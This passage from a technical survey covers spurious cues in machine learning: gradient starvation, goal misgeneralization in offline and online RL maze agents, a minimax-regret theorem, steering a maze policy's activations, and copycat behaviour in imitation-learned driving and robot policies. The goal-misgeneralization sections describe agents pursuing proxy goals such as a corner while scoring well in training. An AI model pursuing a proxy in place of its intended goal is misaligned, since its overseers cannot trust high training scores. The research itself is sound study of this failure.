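The choice of optimizer also affects the bias. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) reports a test on images containing both a digit and a spurious pixel. When the pixel was faint, plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights from small random batches, did better than the newer optimizer Muon because the digit was the dominant feature. When the pixel was bright, Muon did better because it learned both features at once, so simplicity bias is harmful only when the simple feature is the wrong one.

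Gradient starvation is a more specific claim about why the second feature is learned more slowly. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for the way frequent features slow the learning of infrequent ones. In one of its experiments, light intensity revealed whether a photograph showed a cat or a dog, and the network didn't learn other useful features, such as whiskers and the shape of the animal.

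*Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a formal definition. Let z_j be how strongly the trained network responds to feature j, and let s_i be the strength of feature i in the data. Feature i starves feature j if

dz_j / d(s_i²) < 0,

so that making one feature stronger leaves the network less responsive to the other at the end of training. The paper proves that this happens when two features of unequal strength are coupled, again for networks wide enough to behave like linear models. The mechanism is the one in the worked example. Once the strong feature gets most examples right, those examples stop contributing to the gradient, and the weak feature loses most of its training signal.

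In one of the paper's experiments, a network had to separate two curved clusters of points. When the experimenters shifted the clusters slightly so that a nearly straight line could separate them, the network almost entirely ignored the vertical direction. Longer training, dropout, weight decay and the Adam optimizer did not change this.

One experiment used 162,000 photographs of celebrities, of which only 1,387 (0.85%) showed blond men. An ordinary network classified hair colour correctly 94.6% of the time overall, but only 40.4% of the time in the group it classified least accurately. Training on the same photographs with a penalty on large network outputs raised the latter figure to 83.2%, which is good evidence that the dataset already contained the information needed to do better on that group.

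A later paper, *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, notes that the 2020 paper does not explicitly show gradients shrinking during training. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) followed the whole course of training in a two-layer network without the linear approximation. In their problem, the true cue is whether two inputs have different signs, which cannot be determined from either input alone, and the spurious cue is a third input that usually matches the label.

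The network's reliance on both cues grows exponentially at first, but the spurious cue has a large head start. As the network becomes confident on the common cases, the spurious cue suppresses the true one. If exceptions are extremely rare, accuracy approaches 100% on the common cases and 0% on the exceptions, even with enough data to learn the true cue if it were the only one.

Simulations with a constant share of exceptions ended better, with some neurons learning the true cue after about 500 steps while others kept the spurious one. *Complexity Matters* (2024) had earlier found the same division into separate subnetworks, and that networks keep the spurious feature even after fully learning the true one.

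LaBonte and Muthukumar derive the waiting time for a simplified single neuron. If λ is the share of exceptions and γ = log((1 − λ)/λ), the true cue overtakes the spurious one after a time of

log(√γ / w₀) / (2λ(1 − λ)γ),

where w₀ is the true cue's initial weight. With w₀ at 0.01, cutting the exceptions from 3% to 0.3% makes the wait about six times as long.

Most of this evidence comes from classifiers, but Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, saw something similar in maze agents that learned by acting. They trained 96 agents to seek one coloured shape and then another. When the second goal shared its colour or shape with the first, the agents came to value its new feature much less than they otherwise would have, which Brown and Young connect to gradient starvation. Their agents met the goals one after the other rather than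 mixed together, but an agent that learns the corner in its first few thousand steps is in a fairly similar position when it starts learning from the exceptions.

### What offline reinforcement learning adds

A classifier gets a correct label with every example, but a Q-function learns mostly from its own estimates. If those estimates depend on the spurious cue, its training targets in the varied-goal episodes can depend on it too.

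Suppose the object is ten moves away, the empty corner is three moves away, and the discount factor is 0.9. The true value of the next move towards the object is 10 × 0.9⁹, or 3.9. A network that predicts a reward in the corner values the next move in that direction at 10 × 0.9², or 8.1. The target for the preceding move uses the higher of the two values, so it is 7.3 instead of 3.5. Although the transition comes from a varied-goal episode, training on it reinforces the false prediction of a reward in the corner. Its TD error may even be close to zero, because the network's estimate for the preceding move can be too high by the same amount as the target.

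The correction has to start at the object and work backwards. Gupta and colleagues computed the targets from a frozen copy of the network, which they refreshed every 50 gradient steps in the maze. If value moved back one transition per refresh, a 25-move route would need 1,250 gradient steps. Value can spread faster than this because networks generalize between similar states, but they generalize best along the routes that thousands of fixed-goal episodes share. Each transition also appears in only about one of every 60 to 90 batches.

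The CQL penalty works against the false target. Where the routes to the object and the corner branch in a varied-goal episode, the expert turns towards the object, and the penalty lowers the value of turning towards the corner. Because the recordings contain few visits to an empty corner, this is probably the most direct evidence the agent gets that the corner isn't the goal.

The penalty has the same weakness as the classifier, however. It can be rewritten as

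log Σ exp Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a) = −log [exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, a′)],

which is the standard classification loss for predicting the recorded action, with Q-values as the scores. With two available moves it is exactly the logistic loss of the worked example, and the margin is the difference between the two Q-values. The part of CQL that could best correct the corner habit is therefore open to gradient starvation. In most batches the recorded move is the one towards the corner, and once the network predicts it confidently, those transitions stop teaching it anything about the object.

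Unlike in the worked example, longer training can make the agent worse here. The penalty can always fall a little further if the gaps between Q-values widen, and only the TD error limits this widening, which is why reward often declines late in training. So an offline agent has a limited period in which to improve, from when the rare episodes begin to correct the corner habit until the penalty dominates training.

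### Whether pessimism helps or harms generalization

Some researchers suspected that CQL's deliberate pessimism was why offline agents do poorly in new environments. Wang and colleagues give a different reason for behavioural cloning beating the offline methods in Mediratta and colleagues' tests on new levels. They argue that without environment labels, an offline method finds the best policy for the average environment, which may be a bad policy in each real one, while cloning copies a teacher whose behaviour may suit them all.

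Wang and colleagues do not blame pessimism itself. They built two algorithms that make pessimistic estimates separately for each training environment, and proved that the resulting policy comes close to the best average reward in new environments. One part of the remaining gap shrinks as the number of training environments grows, and the other depends on how well the recordings cover good behaviour. But the guarantee only holds for new environments drawn from the same mix as the training ones. In the skewed dataset, 97% of the mazes are corner mazes, so an agent that always went to the corner could come close to meeting the guarantee.

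In *Generalization in offline RL*, Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026) argue that the pattern of pessimism matters more than the amount. They trained networks to control a two-jointed arm from four shoulder positions, each a quarter-turn apart, and tested them at other rotations. The correct values are the same at every rotation. In one condition, the training values were too low by the same amount in all four positions. In the other, the error differed between positions. The table gives the average test return, where 1 is about the best possible.

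| Largest underestimate | Same in all positions | Different between positions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.23 |

Pessimism ten times as large as the best return did no harm when it was symmetric. Weltevrede and colleagues also proved, for infinitely wide networks, that a very pessimistic but symmetric set of values can generalize perfectly where a mildly pessimistic, asymmetric one fails. The experiments cover only one simple environment with an exact symmetry, and in this test the experimenters supplied the pessimistic values. In real offline training, the pattern of pessimism depends on which actions the dataset covers.

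In the skewed maze dataset, the values of the moves should change if someone moves the object. But the penalty lowers the value of whatever the expert didn't do, and in 97% of episodes the expert was heading for the top right corner. Across thousands of mazes the network learns low values for moves that lead away from that corner, and it learns the opposite from only 200. The penalty therefore biases the values toward the spurious cue. If this explanation is right, reducing the penalty would not be enough to fix the agent, and it would also weaken the correction that the penalty supplies in the varied-goal episodes. Gupta and colleagues tried penalty weights of 1 and 4 and kept 1, but a fair test would have to vary the weight and the skew separately and record where the agents go when the object moves.

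## How many varied episodes are enough, and what the agent learns below that number

In the skewed maze dataset, the goal has a random position in 200 of 6,200 episodes, or 3.2%. Gupta and colleagues report maze results only for that mixture, so they don't show how the agent would have done with 1% or 10%. Several other experiments vary how much the training contradicts the spurious cue, but they all use agents that learn online, acting in the environment throughout training and learning from the results.

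### A little variation in CoinRun, a lot in the maze

CoinRun is a Procgen platform game in which the agent starts at the left, gets past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues first trained agents on levels where the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. These agents learned to run right, and when the coin lay somewhere else they usually ignored it. The researchers then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. To distinguish lack of skill from pursuit of the wrong goal, they counted agents that died or got stuck separately from agents that missed the coin but reached the end of the level. With random coins in just 2% of the training levels, agents missed the coin far less often, and larger shares reduced the misses further.

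The maze experiments varied the size of the region where the cheese could lie, from a single square in the top-right corner to a 16 × 16 block. Agents got better at finding cheese in the rest of the maze as the region grew, but they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. Location is still useful with a 5 × 5 region, for example, because heading for the top right always brings the agent close to the cheese, even though the cheese is rarely in the exact corner. The agent can go there first and then look for the cheese.

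When Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment with coins spread evenly over the last 20% of the level, the resulting agents found coins anywhere. So variation within a small region was enough in CoinRun but not in the maze. This may be because an agent that simply runs right will overshoot many of those coins, and so earn less reward in training. In the maze, an agent that heads for the top right goes wrong only in the last few steps.

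Another of their experiments shows that an agent can pursue the wrong goal even when its experience contains evidence against that goal. In Monster Gridworld, an agent gains 1 for each apple and loses 1 whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which earn no reward but destroy monsters on contact. The best policy is to collect shields while there are monsters and apples once the monsters are gone. One agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters are almost always present. In 200-step tests, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone and ate fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes.

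The agent trained on 25-step episodes was rewarded for apples and never for shields, so its training did distinguish the two goals. But an agent that always preferred shields would still have scored well in episodes that short. The trained agent collected fewer shields than an agent pursuing only shields would have, so what it learned fell between the two extremes. Training on 100-step episodes, which include stretches without monsters, was enough to fix the problem.

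### When ignoring the goal is nearly optimal

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, turn this idea into a theorem. A level θ is a maze with a particular arrangement of walls, starting point and cheese. The true goal R rewards reaching the cheese. A proxy goal R̃ rewards reaching the corner, but no agent trains on it. V^R(π; θ) is the expected return (total discounted reward) of policy π in level θ under goal R.

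A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true one:

argmax V^R̃(π; θ) ⊆ argmax V^R(π; θ)

Mazes with the cheese in the corner meet this condition, so training on them never discourages an agent from seeking the corner. A level is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal earns a true-goal return more than C below the best possible. Most mazes with the cheese elsewhere are C-distinguishing for some C, because an agent could go to the corner and stay there without reaching the cheese. The share of C-distinguishing levels is α in training and β in later use, and the dangerous case is when α is small and β is large.

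Training is never perfect, so any policy whose average return is within a tolerance ε of the best counts as an acceptable result of training. Returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. By the theorem, if α ≤ ε, some acceptable policy pursues the proxy goal perfectly in use and falls more than βC short of the best return there.

The proof constructs such a policy. In each distinguishing level, let it follow one of the proxy-seeking policies that lose more than C, and in every other level let it follow any policy that is optimal for the proxy. It loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels, by definition. In the distinguishing ones it can lose at most 1, because returns lie between 0 and 1. Its average return in training is therefore at least

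best return − α × 1 ≥ best return − ε,

which makes it acceptable. In use, it loses more than C in a share β of the levels, or more than βC on average.

Suppose we count every varied-goal maze as distinguishing, so the skewed maze mixture has α = 0.032, and training gets within ε = 0.05 of the best return. An agent that always goes to the corner and earns nothing in the varied mazes falls at most 0.032 short of the best return, so it counts as near-optimal. If it then faces only distinguishing mazes with C = 0.5, it loses more than half of the maximum return.

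Raising α above ε does not guarantee a good agent. With α = 0.1 and the same tolerance, the theorem no longer applies. But a corner-seeking agent that often runs into the cheese by accident might lose only 0.4 on average in the varied mazes, for a total loss of 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, which is still within the tolerance.

The theorem shows only that a bad result is possible. Whether training produces one depends on which policies the network and learning algorithm tend to produce, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately leave out. A designer also can't know ε in advance, because it measures how far from perfect training ends. The theorem is still useful because it explains why a high average score is weak evidence that the agent learned the right goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove a guarantee for an idealized method that trains on whichever levels the agent handles worst.

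### Ten percent in two environments, one percent in a third

They then tested ordinary training by using PPO to train agents on a steady supply of new levels from three kinds of small maze, each built on a 13 × 13 grid. The share of distinguishing levels ranged from 0.00001 to 0.1. For comparison, they also trained some agents on no distinguishing levels and others on only distinguishing levels. They tested each trained agent on 256 distinguishing levels.

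| Environment | True goal | Proxy goal | Approximate share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | reach the cheese | reach the top-left corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | reach the cheese | reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | open chests | collect keys | 10% |

Below these shares, the agents still did well on the non-distinguishing levels. On the distinguishing levels, they scored highly on the proxy goal, so this was goal misgeneralization.

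The 10% figures are less certain than the 1% figure, because 10% was the largest share tested below 100%. The nominal shares also slightly overstate how much the agents could learn, because some "distinguishing" mazes in the corner environment provide no evidence against seeking the corner. In these mazes, the mouse can't reach the cheese, or the cheese happens to be in the corner.

Agents trained below the threshold still succeeded some of the time. The experimenters tested one trained agent at each share of varied episodes, keeping the walls and starting point fixed while moving the cheese through 122 positions. Agents trained with larger shares reached the cheese in more of those positions. An agent's success can therefore vary widely across the maze in ways that its average score doesn't show.

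If imperfect training were the only problem, longer training should shrink ε and so reduce the share of varied episodes needed. In Cheese on a Dish, much longer training helped only slightly.

### Why no percentage carries over to recorded data

The skewed dataset's 3.2% share of varied episodes should be plenty by the standard of CoinRun and Cheese on a Dish, but it is only about a third of the share needed in Cheese in the Corner, the experiment that most resembles the dataset. These results don't really conflict, because the share needed depends on what the spurious cue is, how much the agent loses by following it, and how the experimenters vary the goal. Agents stop following the dish more readily than the corner, possibly because the dish moves from maze to maze while the corner stays put, though the experiments do not isolate the reason. CoinRun's threshold could also be below 2%, since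 Langosco and colleagues did not try smaller shares.

A percentage also doesn't show how many examples the agent saw. The study's standard training run covered 100,000 levels and 200 million steps. If the CoinRun agents followed that standard, the 2% of levels with random coins would be 2,000 different levels, or 4 million steps if those levels took about as long as the others. The skewed dataset has a larger percentage of varied levels, but only a tenth as many of them and at most 6,000 transitions from them.

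An online agent also gets evidence from its mistakes. When it goes to an empty corner, it learns that there is no reward there, which an expert's recordings rarely show. Failed episodes can also last longer than successful ones, so they produce more data. Suppose an agent learned online from the same mixture of mazes, in which 3.2% of episodes are varied. If it reached the object in 25 steps in the other mazes but missed it in every varied maze and ran to the 500-step limit, the varied mazes would make up about 40% of its experience. Expert recordings don't have this effect because the expert succeeds about as quickly in both kinds of maze.

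Shah and colleagues observed an online agent correcting itself in this way. In Tree Gridworld, an agent earns reward by chopping trees, which grow back more slowly when few are left. The agent became good at chopping trees before it learned to conserve them, so it cut down nearly all of them and then earned almost nothing for a long time. This gave it the experience it had lacked, and it eventually learned to leave some trees standing. When the experimenters set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent drove the trees extinct and could not recover.

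One advantage of offline training is that each varied-goal recording contains a complete route to the object. An online agent that has learned to go to the corner may seldom reach an object elsewhere, and so seldom receive the reward that would correct it. But an online agent also trains on an endless supply of new mazes, which keeps it from memorizing the varied ones.

The theorem applies only partly to offline training because it relies on returns being between 0 and 1. Under that limit, total failure in 3.2% of mazes lowers the average return by at most 0.032. The losses used in offline training have no upper limit, so a few confidently wrong predictions can account for most of the loss, as in the worked example with two cues. A corner-seeking network can therefore have a high training loss despite a high average return, unless it memorizes the exceptions.

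So 3.2% is hardly a safe share for recorded data and may well be too low, but none of these experiments gives the right number. Finding it would mean extending the two training runs suggested earlier to mixtures in between, varying the share and the count separately. One series of datasets could keep the total at 6,200 episodes and include 62, 200, 620 or more with varied goals. A second could keep the same 200 varied-goal episodes and raise their share by removing fixed-goal ones. With 1,800 fixed-goal episodes left, for example, the share would be 10%.

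### A network that seeks both the corner and the cheese

The theorem's bad policy always pursues the proxy, but real agents are less consistent. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues trained, a network with 3.5 million parameters. In its training mazes, the cheese was always in the top-right 5 × 5 region. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top right, and in a few mazes it reached neither.

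They first tested whether the network's choice between the cheese and the corner was predictable. They ran the network in 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 that had the cheese outside the training region and a decision square, where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A logistic regression predicted the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time using three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. The network was less likely to go to the cheese as each distance grew.

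The distance from cheese to corner mattered most for prediction. Without it, accuracy fell to 75.9%, whereas dropping either of the other two lowered it by less than one percentage point. An efficient cheese-seeker would have no reason to use this distance. Mini and colleagues also examined networks trained with regions of other sizes, from 3 × 3 to 15 × 15, and all of them were less likely to go to the cheese when it was farther from the corner. The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese had a less consistent effect, with no effect in three of the 13 networks and the opposite effect in one. Networks trained with a 1 × 1 or 2 × 2 region did not pursue cheese outside the top-right area.

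The researchers then looked for where the network represents the cheese's position. About halfway through the network, its activity consists of 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid that roughly corresponds to the maze. They watched this activity as the cheese moved and picked out 11 channels that seemed to track it. To test this, they ran the network in one maze while replacing those 11 channels with their values from another. The network's preferred action at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore carry mostly, though not exclusively, the position of the cheese.

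Changing just one of the 32,768 numbers at that layer was often enough to send the mouse somewhere else. The researchers measured this effect with the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct moves along the route to a chosen square, which lets long routes be compared with short ones. The mean was 0.647 when they raised one value in the best channel and 0.695 when they raised a value in each of the 11 channels. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that they did not find. The mouse was hardest to steer to squares far from the route to the top-right corner.

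They could also weaken one tendency or strengthen the other. They recorded the network's activity with and without cheese in the maze, then subtracted the difference (the cheese vector) as the network ran, which made it much less likely to turn towards the cheese. Adding a similar vector for the corner made it more likely to go to the corner, and making both changes at once produced both effects. However, adding the cheese vector did not increase cheese-seeking, and subtracting the corner vector did not reduce corner-seeking.

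This network learned online, in mazes where the cheese was always near the corner, without the rare exceptions of a skewed dataset. Its behaviour still suggests a way to interpret the offline results. An agent that earns a middling reward on random goals may have learned to recognize the goal object but to go to it only when it is near enough to its usual place, rather than being halfway between two policies everywhere. If so, more varied episodes might help mainly by increasing the distance from the corner at which the agent still goes to the object. It is unknown whether the agent trained on the skewed dataset works like this, but it would be easy to test by moving the object step by step away from the corner.

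### Two parts of one agent can learn different cues

PPO trains an actor, which chooses actions, together with a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the actor's training. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that the two had learned different things. They showed the critic 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and highest when the agent was touching the end wall. The coin made no discernible difference.

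The critic had learned to value the wall, and an actor that had learned the same cue would have stopped there. When the experimenters made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it and kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall, so the actor had learned to move right. This difference can't be seen in ordinary levels, because running right always ends at the wall.

This split can't occur in the offline maze agent, which has no separate actor. But many other offline methods train both an actor and a critic, and in those methods a critic that values the right thing would not guarantee an actor that pursues it. The reverse also holds, so inspecting the value estimates is no substitute for watching what the agent does.

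### Which features win, and what earlier training leaves behind

When the colour and shape an agent was trained on no longer appear in the same object, it may follow the colour, the shape or some mixture of the two. Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent mostly followed colour, going to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding trials in which it had to cross the line to reach the gem.

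Brown and Young found that agents in their mazes usually followed shape rather than colour. They trained 96 agents on two goals in turn and another 12 to seek a single coloured shape, with 3 million training steps per goal. They then tested every agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including colours and shapes it had never seen, for 100 episodes per pair. The preferences were fairly consistent. A model that gave each object a single score for each agent correctly predicted the favoured object in about 90% of the clear cases held back from fitting.

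On average, agents followed shape more than colour, but not for every object. An agent trained on a red cross mostly sought crosses, while an agent trained on a red diamond mostly sought red things. Agents were most drawn to crosses and least drawn to black, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. The network and the drawings both affect these results, so neither study supports a general rule about colour and shape.

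To predict such preferences from an agent's training, Brown and Young fitted a table M of how strongly training on each feature raises the value of every other feature. If φ lists the features of the training goal and φ′ those of another object, the value of that object after training is

v(φ′) = φ′ᵀMφ / φᵀMφ,

taking the goal's own final value as 1 and starting from zero. A second stage of training works the same way, except that it only has to make up the difference between the new goal's current value and 1. The following values apply this formula to their fitted numbers.

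| Training goals | Value of red | Value of cross shape | Value of diamond shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| red cross | 0.33 | 0.67 | −0.04 |
| red diamond | 0.56 | −0.14 | 0.44 |
| red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.42 |

After training on the red diamond, the agent already values a red cross at 0.42 because it is red. The second stage can add only the remaining 0.58, divided between red and the cross shape. The agent ends up valuing crosses much less than one trained on the red cross from the start, even though both finish training on the same goal. The trained agents show a matching pattern, which Brown and Young connect to gradient starvation. Reversing the order of two goals that shared a feature often changed the agent's final preferences substantially.

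The diamond's value hardly falls in the second stage, from 0.44 to 0.42. The real agents also stayed attracted to features of the first goal after training had moved on to a second. Across all agents, including 190 trained with an irrelevant object in some mazes, the full model predicted the favored object in 79% to 88% of clear cases, depending on how the researchers treated episodes that ended at neither object. A version that ignored training order fitted almost as well overall, so order explains little of the total variation, though it matters a lot for some pairs of goals. The researchers trained each agent only once and used one kind of network.

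In the maze, an agent that has learned to seek the corner may keep that habit even after someone adds varied-goal episodes late in training. The evidence is indirect. In Brown and Young's experiments where old preferences persisted, the second-stage mazes contained only the new goal, so an agent lost no reward by still preferring diamonds. A varied-goal maze always has an empty corner, and an agent loses reward by going there. Late training on such mazes should therefore do more to remove the old habit than Brown and Young's second stage did, particularly if the agent can visit the corner and find it empty.

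## Imitation learning: copying the expert's last action

In the maze, the corner became a spurious cue because the experimenters usually put the goal there. In imitation learning, spurious cues can also arise without such an arrangement, because the expert's own actions affect later observations. For example, a car slows after the driver brakes. A network can use the slowing to infer that the driver was braking a moment ago and predict, usually correctly, that the driver still is.

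### The brake light

De Haan and colleagues imagine two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One receives images of the windshield and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other receives the same images with the dashboard masked out. Both predict the recorded actions well, but only the second drives well, because the first has learned to brake when the light is on. That rule fits the recordings because drivers usually keep braking for many frames, and the light is on in nearly all of them. On the road, the light stays off until the network brakes, so the first network never starts braking.

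Their causal graph divides each observation into separate features, such as the pedestrian's position, the car's speed and the brake light. Arrows run from the previous state and action to every feature, since together they determine what the camera shows next. Only some features, including the pedestrian's position but not the brake light, have an arrow to the driver's current action. The light still predicts that action because the previous state and action influence both the light and the pedestrian's position, and the pedestrian makes the driver brake. The previous state and action are therefore a confounder in the strict sense, and the brake light is the spurious cue.

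An intervention on the observation would show whether the driver is responding to the brake light or to the pedestrian. The driver would keep driving if someone switched the light on by hand on a clear road, and would brake for a pedestrian whether or not the light was on. De Haan and colleagues write the expert's response to such a change as p(A | do(X)), where A is the action and do(X) means setting the observation to X from outside. Recordings show only p(A | X), how often the action accompanies the observation. De Haan and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, a learner that correctly predicts the response to every intervention must have the right causal graph.

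Recordings alone may not reveal the causal graph. A standard test checks whether a feature still carries information about the action once the previous state and action are known. De Haan and colleagues tried it on MountainCar, a game in which an underpowered car rocks back and forth to climb a hill. The two true causes shared 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information with the expert's action, and the spurious cue, the previous action, shared 0.65. Given the previous state and action, all three figures fell below 0.03 bits, and the spurious cue's was the highest. The test fails because the game is deterministic. The previous state and action already determine the car's position and speed, so these true causes add no new information. Their method therefore uses interventions, either by querying an expert or by doing trial runs.

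### A policy that is 95% accurate and never moves

Suppose a driver in city traffic either brakes or accelerates at each step, and switches between them on one step in 20. A policy that copies the last action is right on 95% of the recorded steps, but if the car starts at rest with the brake on, the policy brakes forever. A policy that relied on the traffic light but misread it one time in ten would be only 90% accurate, yet it would get the car moving.

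Wen, Lin and colleagues named this the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020). They expect it when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the learner can easily recover past actions from its observations. Other papers call it the inertia problem. In *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022), Chuang, Yang and colleagues describe a more dangerous case, in which a pedestrian steps into the road and the copycat car brakes late or not at all.

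Sampling actions from the predicted probabilities wouldn't help much. After a braking step, the copycat gives acceleration a probability of 5%, so it would set off after 20 steps on average, whatever the colour of the light.

The recordings are a skewed dataset. On 95% of steps, the traffic light and the last action predict the same next action, as the object and the corner do in a fixed-goal episode. They predict different actions only on the steps where the expert's action changes. As in the earlier two-cue example, once the network can confidently predict the common steps from the last action, it stops learning about the light from those steps.

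Unlike the maze designers, someone collecting driving data can't easily avoid the skew. Another thousand hours of the same driving would contain the same share of steps where the driver changes action, and a faster camera would make that share smaller. With ten times as many frames per second, the driver would change action on one step in 200, and copying the last action would be 99.5% accurate.

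### Better predictions, worse driving

De Haan and colleagues tested the effect in MountainCar, in Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot) and in three Atari games. They trained pairs of policies with the same architecture on the same demonstrations. For one policy in each pair, the input also included the previous action, either as an extra number or as a symbol on the game screen.

Every policy reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations. Policies that did not see the previous action approached the expert's reward as the number of demonstrations grew, while those that saw it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the policy that saw the previous action had lower validation loss but earned less reward, so choosing between the two by validation loss would have selected the worse policy.

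In these tests, the researchers added the cue themselves. A driving experiment by Dequan Wang, Coline Devin and colleagues (2019), which de Haan and colleagues reproduce, used a more natural cue, the car's own recent path. The networks learned to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V from overhead images, with or without that path.

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out data (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
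| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The network with history predicted the expert's actions better but drove only about half as far as the network without it, with nearly twice the collisions. The collision counts vary too much to be strong evidence on their own, but all three driving measures were worse with history. This happened even though training included deliberate disturbances to the expert's driving, a common way to teach recovery from mistakes.

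Neither experiment shows directly that the networks copied. Wen and colleagues looked for copying in six simulated robots. They hid the robots' velocities, so a clone needed at least two frames to tell how fast it was moving. They trained a separate network to predict each action from the nine before it. For every robot, this network predicted the clones' actions with less error than the expert's, about 8 times less for Hopper and nearly 40 times less for Humanoid. Clones with more predictable actions also tended to earn a smaller share of the expert's reward. Some clones of HalfCheetah, a running robot, never started moving.

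A clone trained on squared error averages out random variation in the expert's actions, which would make its own actions somewhat more predictable even without copying. But Wen and colleagues also found that the clone's internal features contain information about the previous action. In Hopper, they could recover that action from these features and the current action with an error of 0.00038, compared with 0.005 from the current action alone.

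Dropping the history would have been a poor solution, because including it raised reward in five of the six tasks. In HalfCheetah, reward rose from −38 without the history to 820 with it, while the expert earned 1,336. Two frames reveal the robot's velocity, which the clone needs, but also the last action, which misleads it.

### Vehicle speed in recent driving systems

The problem persists in driving. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) introduced a closed-loop simulator and a benchmark for studying it. *DriveMLP* (Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest recent comparison, between planners trained with and without the vehicle's own state (its speed, acceleration, steering angle and rate of turn). The scores below are from nuPlan, a benchmark built on recorded human driving. The planner controls one simulated car while the other vehicles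 follow their recorded paths.

| Network | Training | Without vehicle state | With vehicle state |
|---|---|---|---|
| small network | behavioural cloning | 54.90 | 53.64 |
| transformer | behavioural cloning | 61.25 | 54.76 |
| small network | closed loop | 78.79 | 90.38 |

The same information that lowered the transformer's score under cloning raised the small network's score by more than 11 points when it trained in closed loop. There, the network drives through replayed traffic and earns reward for staying close to the human driver's position and speed. A policy that keeps repeating its last action soon leaves the recorded path and loses reward. Under cloning, the small network's score fell by only about one point, which may be noise, but Canevaro and colleagues note that an earlier planner lost nearly 10 points when its designers added the vehicle's state.

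Other researchers have run tests close to de Haan and colleagues' intervention by giving a trained model a false speed. *Speed in the Blind Spot* (2026) tested general vision-language models on questions about driving scenes. A correct speed improved most models' predictions of the car's future speed. A false one pushed performance below the chance-level reference, and showing the models five frames instead of one rarely helped them detect the mismatch. Their estimates of another vehicle's speed also followed the supplied speed of their own car more closely than the other vehicle's actual speed. The models were over-relying on a useful input, since a car's current speed does help predict its future speed. *CausalVAD* (2026) runs a harsher test, setting the speed to zero or 100 metres per second to see whether a planner checks it against the images.

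Without the cue, a policy can rely on another one instead. *Aero-VPA* (2026) describes a drone policy that copied its last velocity command. When the designers withheld that command, the policy relied on the drone's measured velocity, which carries much the same information. This follows from the causal graph, in which the previous action influences every part of the observation.

### Robots that need a memory

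Results for robot arms are more mixed. Many of the best policies use only the current image or a few recent ones, partly because adding history has often made policies worse. *Workspace Models* (2026) still lists causal confusion and copycat behaviour among the obstacles to policies with memory. But some tasks require memory, such as adding two spoons of sugar to a cup, where the robot has to remember whether it has added the first.

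Modern policies may also fail in the opposite way, by making too little use of their past actions. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, measured how well the previous action predicts the next. Actions were more predictable in policies trained by ordinary regression than in the human demonstrations, consistent with the copycat account. In diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, they were 10 to 100 times less predictable than in the demonstrations. Torne and colleagues conclude that diffusion policies underuse past actions, but part of the gap may come from the random starting point, which makes actions less predictable whatever the policy has learned.

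Predicting many actions at once seems to help. Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*, had a simulated robot enter a seven-digit password on buttons that changed places in each episode, so it had to keep track of how many it had pressed. They then estimated that count from the policy's internal features. The error was 7.2 times as large on the robot's own attempts as on expert recordings for policies that predicted 10 actions at a time, but only 2.9 times as large for those that predicted 50. One possible reason is that a longer run of actions is more likely to include a change. If the expert changes action on one step in 20, as in the worked example, a run of 10 actions contains a change about 40% of the time and a run of 50 about 92% of the time, and copying the last action is a poor way to predict a run that contains a change.

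In another experiment, Sobol Mark and colleagues trained the network to report the correct number of presses, which the robot has to remember. Its reports became more accurate on unseen expert recordings, but on the robot's own attempts their accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and the success rate fell from 56% to 19%. The network had evidently learned to infer the count from a cue that tracks it only in expert recordings. They attribute this to poor coverage, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length and near-perfect demonstrations contain very few of them.

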